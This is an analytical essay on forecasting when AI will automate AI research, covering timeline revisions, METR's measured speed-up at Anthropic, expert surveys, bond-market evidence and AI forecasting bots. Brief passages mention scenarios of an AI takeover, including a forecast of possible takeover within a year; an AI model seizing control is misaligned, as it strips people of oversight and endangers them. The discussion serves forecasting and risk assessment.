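|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median: 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median: 2028; others from the later 2020s to the early 2030s |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
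| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | SAR | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | SAR | All the authors: probably during 2027 |

SAR is harder to reach than the Automated Coder, so a forecaster who goes from predicting an Automated Coder in late 2029 to predicting SAR in 2027 has shortened their timeline by more than the roughly two years between those dates.

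The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the models behind *AI 2027*. It attributed a significant part of that change to expecting less help from AI before coding was fully automated. Later evidence seemed to support the change. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project found that its quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, a figure it later raised to roughly 75%. The boost that AI gave to research was about 17% of the boost predicted in the scenario.

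By April the dates were moving earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave several reasons, including new models that had kept up the fast trend since 2024. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, which shortens any remaining wait by 27% if the doubling is steady. Kokotajlo also reduced the task length required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, which brings the date forward by about six more months at four months per doubling. This second change rests on how impressive Kokotajlo found one model, Claude Opus 4.6, while the first rests mostly on measurements.

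The August update moved the dates only slightly. The authors wrote that their methods and evidence had improved, so they felt "somewhat more confident".

### A result the model had nearly ruled out

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the assessment implied a progress multiplier of 1.7, meaning that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a multiplier that high by November. The new figure also put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

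They responded by keeping only the runs that agreed with METR's estimate, which were fewer than 4% of the total. In the median run they kept, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026, and SAR arrived in February 2027. They then added a second condition, a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026. This moved the dates later because it implied slower growth in the multiplier than in most of the runs that reached 1.7 in November.

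They also made simpler forecasts, most of which extend a recent trend without any feedback from automation:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on whether the method allows for uncertain parameters |
| Extend engineers' reported productivity gains exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
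| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | December 2027 if staff reports are accurate; July 2027 if all the speed-up came in the past year |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, assuming self-sustaining acceleration | During 2027 |
| Keep model runs with a multiplier of 1.7 in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |
| Also require a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026 | Later than February 2027 |

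The dates agree fairly well, but most of the methods use data about one company, Anthropic, over roughly the same period. If its engineers overestimate their productivity, or METR credited AI with too much of the speed-up, several rows are wrong for the same reason.

Keeping only the matching runs also treats a rough estimate as a firm one. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3, and its guess that AI caused 80% of the increase was also uncertain. In an invented example, 60 of 100 runs have a multiplier of 1.2, 36 have 1.4 and 4 have 1.7. Suppose METR's evidence is half as likely if the true multiplier is 1.4 as if it is 1.7, and a quarter as likely if it is 1.2. Weighting the runs accordingly raises the share of the fastest ones from 4% to 11%, while keeping only those runs raises it to 100%. A forecaster who trusts the old model even a little should therefore shift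 toward the fast runs, but by less than filtering would.

Drawing on more than the filter, the authors judged that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and that AI able to outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks had a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. For both forecasts, they assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development by much. The AI Futures Project itself wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

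### Where the model may have gone wrong

Lifland and colleagues considered whether the model's parameter values or its equations were wrong. They called the analysis "highly preliminary" and reached no strong conclusion. The first possible error on their list concerns coding by AI that is close to the Automated Coder milestone. An error there would fit the model's history, because in December 2025 they had lowered their estimate of how much AI helps before coding is fully automated, and eleven months later AI's help at that stage surprised them.

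Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes another, more specific mistake, which concerns software tasks that a computer can check easily. Its author had expected AI to handle tasks of this kind that were about four times as long as those in METR's test suite, but the factor now seems to be around 20. If much of the coding in an AI laboratory is of this kind, a model built on the average time horizon would predict that AI becomes useful there later than it actually does.

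An older forecast shows how much one bad parameter can matter. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra built Bio Anchors, a model that estimated the date of transformative AI from the computing power that training it might need. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computing power, but assumed that algorithms improved by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at 30% a year and 243 times as efficient at 200%. Cotra wrote at the time that she had researched this part of the model very little.

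### Does METR's finding support the new dates?

Karthik Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but grew less comfortable with that position. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, an essay of 22 November, Tadepalli (2026) argues that extra computing power for experiments probably caused part of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main explanation, but training and experiments are separate uses of chips. If AI caused 40% of the extra speed rather than 80%, a doubling of speed implies a multiplier of 1.25, which would have been much less surprising under the AI Futures Model.

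Tadepalli's other objection is that after SAR, an AI that outperforms people at AI research may still lack the data it needs to master medicine or law. METR studied only the progress of AI research, so its report gives no reason to think that the step from AI research to other fields is easy. People who expected superintelligence to come late because of that step can accept all of METR's findings without changing their minds.

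Davidson (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*, concluding that the METR report was strong evidence that full automation of AI research would come sooner, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. Davidson divides the feedback loop behind such an explosion into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The first link now looks much stronger. The second looks slightly stronger, because progress roughly doubled without being held back by a shortage of chips for experiments, though one could still come later.

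Davidson also argues that sceptics can't avoid the evidence, because those who doubt that AI supplied the extra labour must still explain why progress sped up, and should conclude that the third link is stronger than they thought. This argument works against someone who attributes the speed-up to an easier kind of progress, such as the recent gains from reinforcement learning, but not against Tadepalli. If a company bought more chips for experiments, that outside input raised research effort, and none of the three links needs to be stronger.

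### Asking people about it

Surveys are another way to combine evidence, besides simulations. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters (METR, 2025). The experts had experience in machine learning research or AI forecasting, and only one had a doctorate in computer science.

The main question, described earlier, was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) conservatively estimate that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, or about a millionfold in six years. On that estimate, a "yes" would require a millionfold rise in two years, or a thousandfold each year.

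Under the survey's rule, a team has about three months to adapt the older algorithms to more computing power. A hypothetical panel of experts decides whether two models perform equally well by comparing their economic value. This lets the measure include skills that no single benchmark covers, but two panels could easily disagree.

| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
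| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition nearly closed the gap, but only because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. With eight experts, the median is the average of the two middle answers, so a half-point difference in it means nothing. Still, it is odd that evidence of this kind left the experts' median essentially unchanged. Perhaps the experts who gave 20% already expected AI to reach that level, or thought that chips would limit progress even if it did.

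A high score on RE-Bench, whose tasks last about a day, gave both groups very little information, since many forecasters already expected AI to surpass people on it by 2027. The groups disagreed more about a third condition, in which a panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers. If that happened, the expert group thought threefold acceleration was more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

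The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about what acceleration would do to the world. The survey asked about four extreme outcomes, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID. The median expert gave each outcome a probability of more than 18%, and the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. When told to assume a threefold acceleration, both groups raised their figures by similar proportions, which did little to narrow the gap. For example, tripling both figures would give 54% and 1.5%. The experts generally took the acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived. The superforecasters were divided on that, and doubted that even general intelligence would overcome physical obstacles and human intervention so fast.

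METR warned that these medians are fragile because participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. METR's later finding of a doubling at Anthropic leaves the main question open because it used a different baseline and measure.

Larger groups of experts disagree with the AI Futures Project about fairly simple trends. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks in 80% of attempts. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. By May 2026, the record at that success rate had passed three hours. At Kokotajlo's doubling time of four months, it would reach eight hours in about half a year.

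### Is mathematics a preview?

Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's main argument is about the kind of work AI does well. AI has solved famous mathematical problems by persisting and by connecting ideas from distant fields, but there is little sign that it can invent a new branch of mathematics. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, because an AI company mainly wants a training method that works, while mathematicians want to understand why something is true. As an example, he cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented the transformer,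 the design behind today's language models, two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

This is a good reason to expect AI to find many improvements without brilliant new theory. But a computer can check a proof quickly, whereas testing a training method may take weeks on thousands of chips, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The seven public records of algorithmic progress that METR examined showed no clear acceleration by August 2026, when mathematics was probably speeding up. If AI research resembles mathematics as closely as Patel believes, such records should soon start to rise faster.

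In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who objected that AI was far less useful in ordinary work. He agrees that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity, and he doesn't think they can do every office job. His forecast therefore requires AI research to be easier to automate than many jobs that seem simpler.

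According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security had improved. A warning that something could happen within a year may be a good reason to act, but nobody can score its accuracy unless it includes a probability.

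### A loop five to ten times too weak

Ramez Naam, a technology writer who predicted the fall in solar and battery prices, reached the opposite conclusion six weeks before METR's report. He argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that current data suggest the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies, but thinks that each advance takes more resources than the last and that companies may need better AI just to keep up their present pace.

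Naam's estimate is much more pessimistic than that of Cunningham and colleagues, whose central figure would have to rise by only about two-thirds to reach the threshold. He also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. That is still true if "runaway" means self-sustaining, but it is harder to claim that progress hasn't sped up at all now that METR has looked inside Anthropic. Naam acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

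Naam's later evidence is harder to dismiss. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of METR's time horizon with OpenAI's and Google's reports of how AI performs on their internal work. At 80% success, time horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap for the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than a hundredfold.

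A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the forecast by about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the gap and the delay will both grow. Redwood Research puts the difference between METR's tasks and ordinary tasks inside AI companies at only a factor of two or three, and doesn't see it growing quickly. Part of the disagreement arises because Naam uses horizons inferred from an index, while Redwood uses METR's test suite. Several more months of internal data from the same companies should show whether the gap is widening.

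### What researchers said would change their minds

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They define an intelligence explosion more strictly than usual, requiring a process that eventually sustains itself without human intervention. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

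The participants disagreed about how hard it would be. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected to need conceptual breakthroughs. Company researchers said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Sceptics countered that companies have investors to impress, and some participants noted that believers are more likely to join those companies. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the former to be harder for AI. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power.

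The sample can't show how common these views are, because only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and ten of those came through personal contacts and recommendations. The answers about evidence are more useful. Eight participants would watch coding ability, and five wanted a demonstration such as success in a mathematics competition, a new algorithm or a model trained without human help. AI has since gone far beyond competition mathematics. If the sceptics who named that kind of evidence still hold the same views, mathematics was probably not the source of their doubt.

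### Sound updating or too little uncertainty?

Large revisions can be justified. A forecaster who learned that AI was already speeding up research by 70% and kept the same dates would be ignoring evidence. But good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expect to raise a probability to 60% next month, they already have a reason to raise it now.

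The AI Futures Project does fairly well on this test, since it pushed its dates back in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also gave lower odds of full automation before 2028, and the forecast shifted towards faster progress the following year. Mowshowitz thinks that the November revisions fail the test anyway, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving and people paying attention should have revised their forecasts months earlier. He puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at a little less than 50%.

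The size of the revisions matters as well as their direction. If forecasts use evidence correctly, the squared changes in a probability, including the last jump to 0 or 1, should add up on average to p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast. For a first forecast of 30%, that is 0.21. A forecaster who goes from 30% to 10%, then 40%, then 70%, and then sees the event happen has a total of 0.31. One such case could be bad luck, but totals that are too high across many unrelated questions would show that the forecaster overreacts to news. The AI Futures Project's record is too short for this test, and its changes of milestone make the test harder to apply.

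The 4% figure is more informative. If an outsider thought in August that there was a 10% chance that the model's ranges were far too narrow, and that a model with suitably wide ranges would have assigned METR's result a 20% chance, the result should raise that 10% to 36%. This is a substantial change from one observation, but it depends on METR's estimate being roughly right and on how many other outputs people checked, since even a good model should occasionally assign only a 4% chance to something that happens.

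Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth may be exponential or hyperbolic, uncertainty expands so fast that a median may be of little use for decisions. Moving the median from 2028 to 2027 could therefore matter less than a change in the width of the distribution, which headlines about the median leave out.

A few observations would help to distinguish a surprise that a sound model could have missed from a flaw in the model. If outsiders measured the progress multiplier at OpenAI or Google and found about 1.2, the old model would look better and the November revision would look like an overreaction to one company's data. If they found 1.7 again, the old model's forecast was probably too slow, and the forecasters would need an explanation that also fitted the data from before November. The forecasters could also publish ranges for next year's multipliers and count how many results fall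 inside them.

One part of the new forecast can be tested as soon as March 2027. When the only requirement for keeping a run was that it match METR's multiplier of 1.7, SAR arrives by the end of February 2027 in half of the runs kept. If no company is close to SAR in March, about half of those runs will already be wrong.

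## What would it mean for normal forecasting to break?

If no company is close to SAR in March 2027, the AI Futures Project will have made a poor forecast, but its methods will have worked. It stated probabilities, and anyone can compare them with what happened and correct the next forecast. Normal forecasting methods (extending trends, counting base rates, fitting models and asking people for probabilities) break when this cycle stops producing forecasts that beat a simple rule. That could happen in several ways, and each would look different to someone keeping score:

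| Failure | What an observer would see |
|---|---|
| No suitable base rate | People who agree on the facts choose different comparisons and get answers many times apart |
| Trends change before anyone can estimate them | Each estimate is out of date when it appears, and the errors keep pointing the same way |
| Questions lose their meaning | An answer arrives and tells nobody what they wanted to know |
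| Forecasts change the outcome | What happens depends on which forecast people published |
| The useful horizon shrinks | Forecasts stop beating a simple rule at shorter and shorter distances |
| Nobody can score or pay | No judge has the evidence, or no winner has a use for the money |

Base rates are already a problem because they depend on how we measure time. The world economy has changed its mode of growth twice in about 10,000 years, with farming and with industry, which suggests a 0.02% chance of another change each year. Hanson measured time in doublings of the economy instead and expected the next change this century, or about 1% a year if we spread the chance evenly across those years. The second estimate is 50 times the first, though both are based on the same two events.

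Estimating a trend takes time, and halving the period more than doubles the error. Suppose a year of test results gives the slope of a trend line to within 20%. Six months of results have half as many points over half the time, which makes the error 2.8 times as large, or about 57%. If the pace changed every six months, nobody would have a good estimate. But suppose progress runs twice as fast, companies release models twice as often, and evaluators test them all. Six months then contain as many points as a year did, the slope is twice as steep, and the error is back to 20%. This failure therefore depends on whether measurement speeds up along with progress.

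A forecasting question can lose its meaning, as one on the website Metaculus did. The question is whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, as measured by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) agreed with the forecast of 96% but thought the definition too weak to matter for policy. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, the economists Andrews and Farboodi (2026) compared the forecast with 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. The forecast didn't change around the time of 18 of those releases, mostly because it was already so close to 100%.

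Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. Suppose AI research has a 70% chance of accelerating sharply by 2030 if governments do nothing and a 10% chance if they limit the supply of chips. Suppose also that governments will impose the limit only if the published forecast is above 50%. No published number can then be correct, because any forecast above 50% lowers the chance to 10%, and any other forecast leaves it at 70%. If governments react gradually instead, so that a forecast of 44% leads to a 44% chance of the limit, then 44% is correct. Forecasters can avoid the problem by publishing both conditional forecasts, 70% without the limit and 10% with it, but they can only score the one whose condition is met.

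Beliefs about AI could change the economy long before AI does. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect their wealth to determine their share of future AI labour. In the model, they compete to accumulate wealth, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16% before any breakthrough. Even a one-year forecast of such an economy would have to account for what people believe about the next decade.

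If forecasters can see only a certain amount of change ahead, faster progress shortens the time they can forecast. Someone who can forecast AI two years out at today's pace could forecast only about ten weeks out if progress were ten times as fast. A small example came in spring 2026, when a new model nearly reached an expert panel's forecast for December before the panel's survey had closed. Ten weeks would be enough for choosing next month's experiments but not for planning a chip factory.

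### Unsure, or without grounds

A forecast can be very uncertain without failing in any of these ways. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that SAR arrives between 2027 and 2045 admits to knowing little about the date, but others can still score that range and bet against it.

A probability can also express ignorance about the process behind an event. If nobody has tossed a bent coin and every degree of bias seems equally likely, the chance of heads is 50%. After three heads in a row, it rises to 80%. A coin that has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses also has a 50% chance of heads, but three more heads would barely change that estimate.

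The bent coin can be forecast because everyone agrees that past tosses bear on the next one. A forecaster has no grounds for a probability when nobody can say which observations should raise or lower it, or even list the possible outcomes. The date when people stop setting the pace is more like the bent coin. The AI Futures Project changed its dates because of METR's report, and people could argue about whether it had changed them too much. It is much harder to name an observation in 2026 that should change the probability of a particular form of government ten years after people stop setting the pace.

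### Induction, deduction and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of human extinction from AI lack such grounds. They object to governments using these forecasts, though not to their use as an academic exercise or as a guide for private companies. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people reasons they could accept. They argue that a forecaster can supply those reasons in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction.

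Induction needs similar past cases. Insurers have plenty of car accidents to draw on, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which group of drivers they use. Political events are harder, but a country leaving the euro at least resembles other failed negotiations. For extinction by AI, people have used comparisons with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

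Deduction needs a reliable theory, and astronomers have one for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory covers technological progress and governance.

That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, at least 100 times what the lowest quarter of superforecasters said.

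Narayanan and Kapoor show that a good track record, which could otherwise justify trusting someone's judgement without an explanation, can't do so for very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but the second never says less than 1% and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. They calculate that it would take about a trillion questions to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would have the better Brier score.

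The figure of a trillion questions applies only if the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, luck affects both scores in almost the same way, and about 100,000 questions are enough. Nobody will answer that many either, so the point still holds in practice.

Much less of the argument applies to acceleration. The probabilities in dispute are mostly between 5% and 70%, where errors show up quickly. Someone who says 60% about events that really have a 20% chance will score worse than someone who says 20%, with a probability above 90%, after about a dozen independent questions. (Independent questions about AI are scarce, as the forecasting record showed.)

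Induction also works better for acceleration than for extinction. No technology has ever taken over its own improvement, but unlike extinction, acceleration comes in small sizes, as asteroids do, so evaluators can measure a progress multiplier of 1.2 or 1.7 before it reaches 5. Deduction helps only partly, because growth models provide a theory but leave its most important number, the returns exponent, uncertain.

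Forecasters also disagree less about whether the change will happen than about its consequences. In METR's 2025 survey, the median expert's probability of a threefold acceleration was two and a half times the median superforecaster's, but for extreme consequences it was more than 36 times as high. So the objection is stronger for questions about what the world is like after the change than for questions about whether and when it happens.

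Narayanan and Kapoor accept most of this. They think forecasts of AI milestones are useful and that skill at forecasting some milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting others, provided the question has a clear answer and measures something that matters. They also suspect forecasts of extinction are too high, because people who believe in AI's power are drawn to study it. But most errors in forecasts of AI capabilities have been underestimates.

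One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if no estimate of extinction risk can be trusted, they can't be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase that risk. This is a fair objection to their claim about restrictions, but it doesn't answer their argument that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom.

Another reader raised a problem that does apply to acceleration. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids by assuming nobody tries to deflect them. AI has no such natural baseline, because people create and reduce the risk through the same work. A forecast of acceleration "if nobody intervenes" has to specify which existing company and government actions count as intervention.

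### Bets that nobody can collect

Prediction markets turn beliefs into prices by letting people bet, but this works only if bettors expect to benefit from winning. Suppose a contract pays $100 if AI causes human extinction by 2035. Even a buyer who was certain of extinction would pay nothing for it, because nobody would be alive to collect, so a price near zero is no evidence of what traders believe.

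Abundance causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a contract pays $100 if AI makes everyone ten times as rich, and a trader thinks there is a 50% chance of that. A common assumption is that an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to someone ten times as rich. The $100 would then be worth $10 in today's terms, so the trader would pay at most $5 for a 50% chance of getting it. An observer who read that price as a probability would conclude that the trader saw only a 5% chance.

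Someone who bets on extinction can't collect after it happens, so they have to be paid first. In a January 2023 post, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish imagine someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and otherwise expects the same income as now. If this person borrows $10 at no interest, the expected repayment is only $5. Borrowing stays attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%. The borrower benefits immediately, whether or not anyone survives, but the lender has to trust someone who sees a 50% chance of never repaying.

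Bets that depend on other people changing their minds have the same problem. An investor who expects AI to raise interest rates can short government bonds, which makes money when rates rise. But if an AI takeover happened overnight, as in the fastest scenarios, rates might not rise before it was too late.

It is much easier to bet on when people will stop setting the pace of progress. SAR could arrive while shops, banks and courts still work as they did the week before, and $100 still buys what it did then. The payment problem gets worse the faster things change after the event and the longer the payout takes.

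### Interest rates as a forecast

Chow and colleagues wanted a forecast from people with real money at stake, so they looked at a market that is already enormous. The real interest rate is what lenders earn after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and people who expect to be dead have even less. Either belief reduces the supply of savings, so borrowers have to offer more. The simplest version of this is a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

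real interest rate = d + s × g

Here g is the expected growth rate of consumption, s is how strongly people prefer to spread consumption evenly over time, and d is how much they discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it. If d is 1% and s is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

If growth next year has a 90% chance of being 2% and a 10% chance of being 30%, the full version of the model gives an interest rate of about 5.3%. This is lower than 5.8%, the weighted average of the interest rates for the two outcomes, because an extra dollar is worth more to people if they haven't become rich, so the low-growth outcome counts for more. A 2% chance of extinction, with ordinary growth otherwise, would produce a rate of about 5.1%. Someone who saw a rate a little above 5% could therefore tell that investors thought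 something dramatic might happen, but not whether it was rapid growth or extinction.

At the end of 2022, the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6%. The model used by Chow and colleagues gave a rate of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as farming or industry did. It gave 5.9% with probabilities based on Cotra's forecasts, and about 16% with a 50% chance of such AI by 2027. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors either thought transformative AI was unlikely to come soon or were making a mistake worth about $1 trillion in the US government bond market alone.

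Expected growth does not always raise interest rates. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) explain that rates need not rise if growth is risky enough, because people save more when they fear losing out. Growth also has no effect on rates if people care only about how much they have compared with others. Rates may not rise if new goods keep money valuable however rich people become. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) likewise objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". A billionaire in 1900 could buy a hundred carriages but no penicillin, and might have saved for a time when it existed.

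Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth. But their data cover only a few decades and a few countries, and include no growth close to 30%.

Andrews and Farboodi measured bond yields, the returns that investors earn by buying bonds at current prices, around the 30 releases. Under the rule, yields should rise if AI news raises expected growth. They fell instead, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. Comparisons with randomly chosen dates suggest that the falls are unlikely to be due to chance, though 30 releases is a small sample.

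Taken literally, a simple version of the standard model implies that the 30 releases together cut either expected consumption growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an outcome that makes money useless, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 2.9 points. Andrews and Farboodi find these figures surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

They also compared two kinds of bonds to check whether the second explanation could be enough on its own. Ordinary bonds pay a fixed number of dollars, while inflation-linked bonds pay more if prices rise. If investors change only their estimate of the chance that money becomes useless, a bond of each kind maturing on the same day should gain or lose value in the same proportion. But ordinary long-term bonds gained more, so something else must have changed too, perhaps expected inflation.

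Other economists have tried to explain how good news about AI could lower yields. According to Blockworks, a second model by Maresca has the safe interest rate falling to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. In that model, workers who can't invest in risky assets save heavily because they fear their wages will lose value. Maresca says that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", but that range is very wide if the other paper gives 16%. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that faster growth would make US government bonds safer by making the government's debts easier to pay. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear matching change in the price of insurance against a US default.

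The type of model may also matter. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren repeated the test and found that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of models that anyone can download.

All this is decent evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but poor evidence about what they expect. A forecaster needs a theory to turn a yield into a probability, and the theories disagree even about which direction yields should move. Interest rates are also a poor guide to when people will stop setting the pace of progress. Like Nordhaus's tests, they concern the whole economy, and bond prices might not respond much until investors expect unusually fast economic growth.

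### Scoring forecasters against one another

Some questions will resolve too late to be useful, or never. For these, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewarding forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. For example, two separate groups might each estimate the chance that people stop setting the pace of progress by 2040. Organisers would score each person against the other group's median, so someone who said 30% when that median was 34% would do well.

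The groups can't talk to each other, so they can't agree to all answer 50%. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why the truth is the natural answer for them to converge on. If a group expects the others to work hard at finding the right answer, its best way to match them is to find it too. The method also covers conditional questions, such as what would have happened without a limit on chips.

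Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that did resolve. Forecasters randomly assigned to it were as accurate as those scored on the real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the method works where people can find evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say, works where evidence is scarce. They point out that the method works only if more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and there is no easier way to guess what others will say. The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring and then published its medians, so in a second round anyone could do well by repeating them.

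Private knowledge causes a further problem when forecasting AI research. Suppose an engineer at a leading company has seen evidence that outsiders see only in redacted form, and puts the chance of an acceleration at 60%. If the engineer expects everyone else to say 20%, the best answer under reciprocal scoring is 20%. The best-informed forecasters can therefore expect a lower score for reporting what they believe, unless the other group has seen the same evidence.

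Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledge that the gains from such methods might be modest and might reach only one to five years ahead, though they think even this would be very valuable. Five years would cover most of the forecasts now in dispute about when people will stop setting the pace of progress, but it might cover very little of what happens afterwards.

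### Could AI do the forecasting?

AI forecasters have improved very quickly. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the people won. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the scores so far:

| Period | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
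| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two results are too close to call a winner. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer.

Bots have also risen in the rankings of the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. In summer 2025, a bot using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win that summer's Cup. In late August, a bot was leading and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written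 a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

A second comparison suggests the same thing but is harder to interpret. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a tie on the institute's own test. Some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the forecasters tested scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none reliably beat it. A tie on those questions may partly reflect that both people and machines stayed close to the market price, so it provides little evidence of how they compare on questions without one.

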